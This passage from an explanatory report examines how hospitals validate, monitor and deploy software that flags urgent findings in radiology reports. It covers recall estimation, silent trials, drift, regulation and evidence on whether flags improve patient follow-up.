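A hospital also has to calculate recall separately for each category of urgency. Suppose a test set has 200 urgent reports, ten of which need a call within minutes. If the software misses five of those ten and five of the other 190, its overall recall is 95%, but it has missed half of the most dangerous findings. Even a large test set can contain too few of the most urgent reports to measure this. Of 1,000 test reports, one Rotterdam radiologist put 13 in the most urgent category and the other put 25. At those rates, a hospital would need about 2,400 to 4,500 random reports to find 59 in that category.

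### Why isn't it enough to check the flags?

Once the software is running, staff can easily check whether each flag was correct. This measures precision but not recall, because nobody checks the unflagged reports, which include every urgent report the software missed.

In the earlier projection, BERT would flag 424 of 10,000 reports, 149 of them correctly. Staff who checked every flag would find a precision of 35%. Recall would be 93% if the 10,000 reports included 160 urgent ones and 50% if they included 300, but staff would see the same flags in both cases.

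To estimate recall, the hospital also has to read a random sample of the unflagged reports. Suppose it reads 1,000 of the 9,576 unflagged reports and finds one that was urgent. Each report in the sample represents 9.576 unflagged reports, so the hospital would estimate that the classifier missed about 10 urgent reports.

| | Reports | Read by staff | Urgent reports found | Weight | Estimated urgent reports |
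|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 424 | 424 | 149 | 1 | 149 |
| Unflagged | 9,576 | 1,000 | 1 | 9.576 | 9.6 |

Estimated recall is 149 ÷ (149 + 9.6), or 94%. Without the weight, it would be 149 ÷ 150, or 99%, which is too high.

The recall estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on a single missed report. The true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to nearly 100%. To show that it was at least 95%, staff would have to read about 3,000 of the unflagged reports and find nothing urgent. That is only a little less work than labelling 3,700 random reports.

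Staff can find misses faster by checking groups of unflagged reports where misses are more likely, such as those that scored just below the cut-off and those in which the radiologist noted a phone call.

A hospital could also look for missed reports by running a stronger LLM over those its classifier did not flag and having a person read any that the LLM flags. Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment* describes a similar check at a US radiology practice, which uses LLMs to extract findings from reports and compares them with the output of its image-reading software.

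The hospital should give each of these groups its own weight. It should also keep reading a random sample of reports, because both models may miss the same urgent ones, and radiologists don't phone about findings whose urgency they haven't recognised.

### Running the software silently

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the classifier processes reports as they arrive, but nobody treating the patients sees its output. This lets the hospital check the classifier on current reports without affecting anyone's care.

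A model's performance can drop sharply in a silent trial. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney swollen by a blockage, in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in earlier testing to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

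That model used images. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* is a closer comparison because it describes software that searches clinical notes, in this case for side effects of immunotherapy. The software ran silently on 884 notes from May to July 2025. It did less well than in tests on old notes, but the drop was much smaller than in the kidney trial. The researchers attributed the drop to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

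A silent trial also shows how common positive cases are in practice. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 20.3% of the test set had a positive outcome, compared with 10.1% of 375 scans in the silent trial in 2020. If the classifier's error rates stayed the same, that drop would more than halve the number of correct flags per false flag.

Larger hospitals can finish the trial sooner. The Washington hospitals would collect 59 urgent reports in less than four days, while a hospital with 100 reports a day would need more than five weeks.

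Reviewers will sometimes find an urgent report that nobody has acted on, and they need a rule for contacting the patient's doctor, as the researchers in Houston did. Reviewing the flagged reports within a day makes sense, since a silent trial would otherwise leave known findings waiting.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites another 2026 review that found no formal guidance on silent evaluation in healthcare. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British silent trial that followed Royal College of Radiologists guidance on deployment. The researchers used the results to choose the software's settings and to prepare a safety case, which documents the software's risks and how the hospital controls them.

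### Switching it on and watching for drift

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a limited pilot, in which a person approves each of the software's actions, before full use. For a report classifier, this could mean prompting radiologists in one department before any alerts go to the wards. The pilot is the first chance to see how people respond to the flags, which a silent trial can't show.

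After that, the software's performance can drift for several reasons:

- **Templates.** If the department renames the "impression" heading "conclusion", a classifier that looks for the old heading may receive the wrong text or none at all.
- **Dictation software.** A new version may change spelling, punctuation or spacing. NegEx's failure to recognise "1.No evidence of tumor" shows how little it can take.
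- **The model.** A supplier may update an LLM without changing its name, and the same prompt can then produce different answers.
- **The patients.** A new stroke unit or cancer clinic changes which findings appear in the reports and how many of them the clinicians already know about.

The pathology paper advises considering revalidation after any change to the model, prompt or interface. A hospital can start by keeping a fixed set of labelled reports, running the old and new versions on it, and having a radiologist review every report whose flag changed. Staff can do this in an afternoon, provided the supplier tells them about the update or lets them stay on the old version until they've tested the new one. But a fixed set contains only old reports, so it can't show the effect of a new template.

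Staff can watch for breakdowns by tracking the number of flags each day. At the rates projected for BERT, the Washington hospitals would get about 47 flags a day, and the count would usually vary between 33 and 60 by chance. A day with 15 flags would suggest that something had broken.

Slower decline is much harder to detect. If recall fell from 93% to 80%, the number of flags would drop by only about 5%. A monthly check of 500 unflagged reports would find about 1.7 urgent ones on average instead of 0.6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Over a year, the difference would be clear, at about 20 instead of 7, but by then the software would have missed hundreds of extra urgent reports at hospitals of that size. Staff therefore need to investigate individual misses, including those found through complaints and incident reports, instead of waiting for the statistics to change.

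It is unclear how often hospitals do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire clinical AI in routine practice.

### What happens when the system is down?

When the software stops working, no flags appear, which looks the same as a quiet day. The danger is greatest if radiologists rely on it. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, an official describes people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead them to fail to act because nothing prompted them.

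The system should show whether it has processed each report, and warn staff if the number processed falls behind the number filed. The hospital could also send a made-up urgent report through the system every hour and raise an alarm if the system doesn't flag it.

Radiologists should phone about urgent findings whether or not the classifier is working, but during an outage someone needs to tell them that the prompts have stopped. If alerts normally go to a safety team, its members could read the emergency CT reports. Once the system is back, it should process the backlog, starting with emergency patients and patients who have gone home. The pathology paper recommends testing this kind of fallback before full deployment.

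### When is the software a medical device?

In the United States, the answer depends largely on how urgent the finding is. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains that software which advises clinicians is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, which can include a radiology report.
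3. It supports the clinician's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the clinician check the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A report classifier meets the first two criteria. An alert about a brain haemorrhage would almost certainly fail the fourth, because FDA considers a clinician making an urgent decision unlikely to have time to check it. FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as a stroke, and alerts a clinician. Another example is software that uses the radiologist's reported findings to advise whether a patient should go to a major stroke centre.

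Software that handles less urgent findings can fall outside the definition of a device. One of FDA's examples is software that analyses a radiologist's report of low bone density and small fractures in the neck and lists follow-up options. It is not a device as long as it also meets the fourth criterion. By analogy, software that listed follow-up options for a lung nodule might not be a device, but the same product's haemorrhage alerts would be. None of FDA's examples covers audits of old reports, so it is less clear whether audit software is a device.

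FDA recommends a plain-language account of the data behind software and the results of validation, even when the software is not a device, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their patients. FDA gives the example of a program, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program still counts as a device, partly because users can't find out whether the development and validation data were independent. Devices may also need FDA clearance or approval before sale.

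In the European Union, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring disease in individual patients. A classifier that alerts doctors about their patients would probably qualify. The manufacturer has to assess whether its software qualifies, according to Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency. The main official guide is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), which is not legally binding.

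Rule 11 of the EU regulation largely determines the risk class. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the class depends on how important the information is to the decision and on the patient's condition. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, but it is in IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration and in III if it could cause death. A haemorrhage alert could therefore be in one of the higher classes. For all three classes, the manufacturer needs clinical evidence and an assessment by an independent organisation, which the EU calls a notified body.

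The EU's AI Act adds further duties. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how University Hospital Bonn dealt with the Act when it installed an LLM on its own server for tasks such as correcting and translating reports. The compliance department decided that the hospital was a "deployer" of the model and not its "provider", so its duties centred on human oversight, transparency and staff training. A hospital that built its own classifier to issue alerts might be classed differently.

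Bonn's other approvals came with conditions that could make a classifier harder to monitor. The data protection officer limited the storage of chats to 30 days, and the works council, which represents employees, agreed on the condition that the hospital not use statistics to monitor individual staff. Under similar rules, a hospital would have to save its monthly sample before the system deleted it, and could not track which radiologists were dismissing correct flags.

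## Does flagging a report change what happens to the patient?

*Real-World Accuracy and Clinician Usage of Artificial Intelligence–Flagged Actionable Incidental Findings*, presented at a US conference in May 2026, describes what clinicians in five emergency departments did when GPT-4o flagged actionable incidental findings in radiology reports. Between 10 July and 28 September 2025, GPT-4o flagged findings in 4,972 visits, or about 61 a day. When a patient was about to go home or move to a ward, the electronic record showed the clinician the finding and the recommended follow-up. The clinician could mark the output as accurate or wrong and record having told the patient, or ignore the prompt.

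Clinicians did not respond to the prompt in 62.5% of visits. In the other 1,864, they accepted 99.25% of outputs as accurate and rejected 14. The researchers later judged 11 of the 14 rejected outputs technically accurate. When clinicians accepted an output, they documented telling the patient in 89.5% of visits, usually by copying GPT-4o's text unchanged.

A third of the flagged visits (1,655) ended with a note that somebody had told the patient about the finding. There was no comparison group, so some of these patients might have heard about it without the flag.

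GPT-4o had an easier task than the Tokyo classifier, which helps explain the gap between its 99.25% and the classifier's 5.5% precision. Clinicians only had to confirm that GPT-4o had described the report correctly, not that the finding needed an urgent call. Incidental findings are also common. Carey, in *Closing the loop on incidental imaging findings*, cites the radiologist Matthew Davenport's estimate that 15% to 30% of imaging in low-risk patients shows at least one. And clinicians chose which prompts to answer, so they may have skipped some doubtful ones.

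The researchers reviewed only flagged visits, so GPT-4o's recall in these departments is unknown. They also did not measure whether patients had the recommended follow-up.

A flag helps a patient only if the system sends an alert, someone acknowledges it, the patient gets the scan or treatment, and that care prevents harm. The evidence gets weaker with each step.

### Sending more alerts

Software that analyses report text flags far more reports than radiologists do by hand. Since 2018, radiologists at Parkland Health in Dallas have been able to add a standard phrase to any report that calls for more imaging, which puts the patient on a list for staff to contact. *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations* (Morton) describes a February 2026 study that compared this system with Meta's Llama-3 70B. In 10,000 randomly selected reports, the LLM correctly flagged 513 that needed follow-up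 imaging, whereas radiologists had flagged 83 using the phrase.

The Parkland team then ran the LLM silently for three months on about 120,000 studies. It flagged 9,600 of them, compared with 1,145 for the phrase. Many of the extra flags were probably false alarms. The LLM flagged 8% of studies in the silent trial, but correct flags made up about 5% of the test sample. If the mix of reports was similar, roughly a third of the 9,600 flags were wrong.

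Radiology Business' *Large language model reads radiologists' notes to flag patients for follow-up imaging* credits the LLM with an increase in scheduled scans, which seems inconsistent with a silent trial. The researchers say further work is needed to find out whether the flags lead to completed imaging.

Northwestern Medicine in Chicago has sent real alerts since December 2020. *Preventing delayed and missed care by applying artificial intelligence* (Domingo, Galal and Huang, 2022) describes the system, which alerts both the patient and the doctor who ordered the scan. It searches for findings in the lungs and the adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys. According to Radiology Business, it processes each report within three minutes of the radiologist signing it. The doctor can use a link in the alert to order a suggested scan, or give a reason for not ordering one.

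Over 13 months the software processed more than 570,000 imaging studies and flagged 5% for lung follow-up, about 70 a day. Its precision was 90%, so about seven of each day's 70 flags were false alarms. Even when a flag is correct, the doctor needs to give it some thought, because the software's recommendation can differ from the radiologist's. In a sample report on *NM Results Management AI*, the team's own website, the radiologist suggests a PET-CT scan or a tissue sample for a growing nodule, while the software recommends a chest CT.

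Northwestern also has an older system in which radiologists flag incidental findings themselves. It handled an average of 233 cases a month from 2015 to 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Incidental findings protocol nets 99% resolution rate*. The newer software flagged about 2,100 reports a month for the lungs alone. The two totals aren't directly comparable because the software also flags findings the doctors already know about, like the growing nodule in the sample report.

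The Parkland and Northwestern systems both search for follow-up recommendations, so they could miss a report that contains none, like the one in HSIB's investigation.

### Getting someone to respond

The best evidence on acknowledgement comes from *Four-Year Impact of an Alert Notification System on Closed-Loop Communication* (Lacson, Prevedello and colleagues, 2014), which studied a 753-bed teaching hospital that gave its radiologists an electronic alert system in January 2010. The system did not analyse text, so the radiologist still had to recognise the finding and raise the alert.

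Compliance with the hospital's policy on timely closed-loop communication of critical results rose from 91.3% in the year before the system to 95.0% over the next four years. The researchers reviewed a random sample of 9,430 reports from before the change and 37,604 from after it, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But they had no comparison hospital, and other safety efforts could have contributed.

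Responses to text-based alerts look less impressive. At Northwestern, doctors interacted with nearly 5,000 alerts over the 13 months, or about one for every six reports flagged for lung findings. This ratio is rough because one patient can have several flagged reports. Northwestern's older system did much better by its own measure, with more than 99% of cases "resolved" in all but two months, but a patient whose case was resolved did not necessarily have a scan.

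Regular audits might also encourage radiologists to make their calls. In an audit study, Marta Heilbrun and colleagues used hand-written rules to search 666 chest imaging reports for 18 critical findings. Radiology Business reports that the rules found 69 of the 75 reports with a critical finding and raised eight false alarms. Trainees labeled the reports, which came from one hospital in late 2013. The study shows that software could shorten an audit, but not that auditing leads radiologists to make more calls.

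### Does the patient get the follow-up?

Two randomised trials show that acting on a flag can get more patients to follow-up. The table compares these trials with two before-and-after studies from a systematic review, *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up* (Aunger, Yip and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | How the system finds patients | What happens next | Follow-up with the system | Follow-up without it |
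|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun, randomised | Software analyses the report | Text messages to the patient | 70% | 54% |
| Murphy, randomised | Software searches records for overdue follow-up and a person checks | Emails, then phone calls, to the clinic | 73.4% | 52.2% |
| Lim, before and after | Software analyses the report | Letters to the doctor | 37% | 21% |
| Desai, before and after | The radiologist fills in a template | Electronic options for the doctor, with three staff checking | 84% | 65% |

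Yun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Compliance Rates*, tested a commercial system at Einstein Medical Center in Philadelphia. The system extracted the recommended scan and its due date from outpatient reports. According to ECRI's *17th HTE Award Finalist Einstein*, patients in one group got a text message three weeks after their first scan. They got another after the due date and, if needed, up to two more at two-week intervals. The control group got no texts until the study period for their follow-up ended.

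In the texted group, 111 of 159 patients had the follow-up on time, compared with 63 of 116 in the control group. That is about one extra patient followed up on time for every six or seven texted, although with so few patients the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points.

The trial probably makes follow-up look more complete than it was, because the team excluded patients who booked a scan but did not complete it (AuntMinnie, *AI boosts patient follow-up imaging compliance*, 2022). The trial also included only reports that named the type of scan, the body part and the due date, so the result may not apply to vaguer reports.

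The control group is still very useful because the other available baseline was misleading. An earlier informal check at Einstein had found that only 24% of patients with lung nodules had their recommended imaging. If the team had compared its 70% with that figure, it would have credited the texts with an improvement of 46 percentage points instead of 16. The earlier check covered different patients, which is a common problem in before-and-after studies. Aunger and colleagues judged 20 of the 21 non-randomised studies they assessed to be at serious or critical risk of bias.

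Murphy's trial was larger but did not use a report classifier. *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers* (Meyer, Murphy and Singh, 2016) describes how software searched the records of about 118,400 patients for warning signs of lung, bowel or prostate cancer without evidence of the expected follow-up. In a related test, the lung software started from chest images that radiologists had already marked as suspicious, according to HealthExec's *EHR triggers can aid in follow-up care for lung cancer*.

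The software flagged 1,256 possible delays. Reviewers checked the patients' charts and confirmed 749, which kept about 500 false alarms from reaching the clinics. The team then contacted half of the trial's 72 primary care clinicians about their patients' delays and left the other half to their usual practice.

The team first sent an email, which led to follow-up for only 11.1% of patients. If nothing happened within a week, someone phoned the clinician or a nurse, and 68.6% of these patients then had appropriate follow-up or a documented reason to wait. The calls did not cause all of this follow-up, because 52.2% of patients in the control group were evaluated without any contact from the team. Calls to nurses worked as well as calls to clinicians, so doctors need not do the extra work.

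Bowel and prostate cancer accounted for nearly all the patients. Only 19 had a suspicious lung finding, too few to show whether the calls sped up their care.

A later trial also found that follow-up of abnormal cancer screening results was better when patients got letters and phone calls than with reminders in the electronic record alone or usual care, according to MLO's *Primary care reminder plus patient outreach intervention improved rates of follow-up*. The National Cancer Institute says researchers randomly assigned 44 primary care practices, with 11,980 patients overdue for follow-up, to four groups. One group had usual care, another had the reminders, a third had reminders plus letters and calls, and the fourth had reminders, letters and calls plus help from a patient navigator.

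A single notice to the doctor seems to achieve less. In *Notification system for overdue radiology recommendations improves rates of follow-up and diagnosis*, Mannix, LaVoye and colleagues searched reports for the words "recommend" and "advised", reviewed the matches by hand, and notified doctors about 177 patients with overdue follow-up. Only 36 then completed it. The doctors decided that another 34 did not need it, and the other 107 were lost to follow-up.

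These results suggest that a hospital should budget for staff to make calls as well as for the software. Many clinicians in the five emergency departments may have ignored the prompt because it was optional and nobody followed up when they did.

### Does it prevent harm?

No trial has shown that a report classifier prevents deaths or serious illness. In Murphy's trial, 13 patients in the group whose clinicians were contacted had a cancer diagnosis within seven months, compared with 10 in the control group. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the trial was not designed to measure health outcomes.

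The trial would have needed to be much larger to show an effect on patients' health. At its rates, contacting clinics about 1,000 patients with delayed follow-up would get about 212 more of them evaluated within seven months. About 3% of the trial's patients had cancer, so six or seven of those 212 would be expected to have it. Earlier diagnosis would help only some of them, since a few months' delay makes little difference to many prostate cancers, and finding an advanced lung cancer a few months sooner may still be too late to help.

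Mannix and colleagues came closer to showing a benefit for individuals. After the 177 notices, doctors found one cancer, one growing mass and two thyroid nodules that needed a biopsy. The study had no control group, so it is impossible to know how many of these would have been found without the notices.

Two studies in Aunger and colleagues' review measured the stage at which doctors found lung cancer. In the larger, with 2,856 patients, the odds of an early-stage cancer were 1.24 times as high with a tracking system as without one. In the smaller, they were 1.94 times as high. Both systems relied on radiologists to tag the reports, and neither study was randomised. The system in the larger study also sent tagged cases to a care coordinator and a team of specialists, so the tags may have been its least important part.

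Finding more early cancers is also an imperfect measure of benefit. Davenport argues that detecting most incidental findings doesn't improve health. His example is thyroid cancer, whose incidence roughly tripled in the United States between 1975 and 2009, almost entirely because doctors diagnosed more slow-growing tumours without symptoms. A patient with such a tumour can have surgery for a cancer that would never have caused trouble. A classifier that gets more patients to follow-up will presumably lead to more of this unnecessary treatment, yet it would look successful in a trial that counts only completed scans.

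### What about emergencies?

Nearly all this evidence concerns findings that can wait for days or months. The live systems at Northwestern and in the five emergency departments look for incidental findings and follow-up recommendations, not brain haemorrhages. Heilbrun's software looked for critical findings, but only in old reports.

Flagging may help less in emergencies because doctors are usually waiting for the result. *Radiology-to-Surgical Consultation Timing for Suspected Appendicitis in the Emergency Department* followed 566 patients at one US hospital whose imaging showed appendicitis. Surgeons evaluated all but one, who was transferred to another hospital, so an alert could hardly have increased the number evaluated.

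Flagging the reports might have saved some time. The median wait from the end of the scan to the order for a surgical consultation was 30.8 minutes, but much of this passed before there was any text for a classifier to analyse. Among the 220 patients with a recorded time for the radiologist's preliminary reading, the median wait from that reading to the order was 10.2 minutes. Even an instant alert that doctors acted on immediately could typically save no more than about ten minutes.

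Appendicitis is a favourable example because the doctor had ordered the scan to look for it. A classifier could do more for an unexpected emergency, such as a pulmonary embolism on a scan done to check on a cancer. Nobody seems to have tested a classifier on such patients in live use.

### Would radiologists phone less?

A radiologist who knows that software is checking every report might make fewer phone calls, assuming the software will alert someone. Developers reply that the software is only a second check. The Parkland team calls its LLM an additional safety net, and its radiologists can still use their standard phrase.

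Whether this reply is convincing depends on what happens after the software flags a report. Suppose a hospital has 100 urgent findings, its radiologists phone about 90 of them, and the software flags nine in ten of the rest. If somebody acts on every flag, about one finding goes uncommunicated instead of ten. If the radiologists then stopped phoning and the software flagged nine in ten of all the urgent findings, about ten would go uncommunicated, the same as before the hospital had the software, but there would be no second check.

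If people acted on only 37.5% of flags, the share of visits in which emergency clinicians responded to GPT-4o, the software would get about three of the ten findings communicated and leave seven uncommunicated. If the radiologists also came to rely on it and phoned about 84 findings instead of 90, nearly 11 would go uncommunicated, which is worse than having no software.

Nobody seems to have measured whether radiologists phone less when software also flags their reports. The closest evidence is from Lacson and colleagues' hospital, where a new alert system offered a less intrusive alternative to paging for less urgent critical results. Radiologists used this alternative for 41% of alerts, a share that hardly changed over four years. Communication improved over the same period, so the less intrusive option did not make radiologists careless. But they still had to raise every alert themselves,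 with no software to catch any they forgot.

The emergency department study gives more reason for concern about the clinicians who receive the flags. They copied GPT-4o's wording unchanged in 84% of the visits where they documented telling the patient. This is reasonable when the output is nearly always right. But a clinician who is used to accurate prompts may assume that a report without one contains no incidental finding. GPT-4o's recall is unknown, so nobody can say how often that assumption would be wrong.

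Hospitals can reduce the risk by showing the prompt only after the radiologist has finished dictating and decided whether to phone. They can also measure it by comparing the share of urgent reports with a recorded call during the silent trial and a few months after the software goes live, to see whether radiologists have begun to leave the job to the software.

### Telling the patient directly

Patients view 44% of radiology reports before the ordering doctor does, according to research cited in Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026). If they understood the reports, many could pursue their own follow-up without depending on an alert reaching the right clinician.

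Pennsylvania has tried something like this by law. Its Patient Test Results Information Act, in effect since December 2018, provides for early notice to patients. Loftus, Kadom and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Early Direct Patient Notification on Follow-Up Completion*, tested that approach in a randomised trial of patients with non-urgent incidental findings. Aunger and colleagues give the results:

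| How the patient heard early | Patients | Completed follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 637 | 60.4% |
| Letter | 593 | 58.7% |
| Online portal | 701 | 36.4% |
| No early notice | 617 | 53.2% |

Only the phone call brought a statistically significant improvement, and it was modest. The portal group did much worse than patients who got no early notice, and that difference was also statistically significant. It is unclear why. Patients liked the portal best. Ben Wandtke, one of the researchers, told Carey that copying the Pennsylvania law elsewhere would be "a huge disservice" to efforts to track incidental findings.

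Yun's text messages had a larger effect than the early notice Loftus and colleagues tested, perhaps because of their timing. A patient with a scan due in six months can easily forget an early notice. Yun's patients got another message when their scan was due, and more if they still hadn't had it. The trials involved different hospitals and measured follow-up differently, so timing is only a plausible explanation, but reminders close to the due date are cheap enough to be worth trying.

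Patients also have to understand the message. Some people now paste their reports into an LLM for an explanation, and hospitals could send a simplified version. The ASCO Post describes a trial of LLM-simplified CT reports in 200 patients with cancer, in which the LLM introduced clinically relevant errors. When a scan shows a possible cancer, a short message saying that it found something needing follow-up, with a number to call, would be safer than an unchecked summary.

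Notifying patients directly works best alongside an alert to their doctor, though critical findings still require a phone call. At Northwestern, patients get a letter online or by post seven days after the alert, asking them to contact their doctor if they haven't already discussed the finding. The delay gives the doctor time to call first, and the letter reaches patients whose doctors have ignored the alert.
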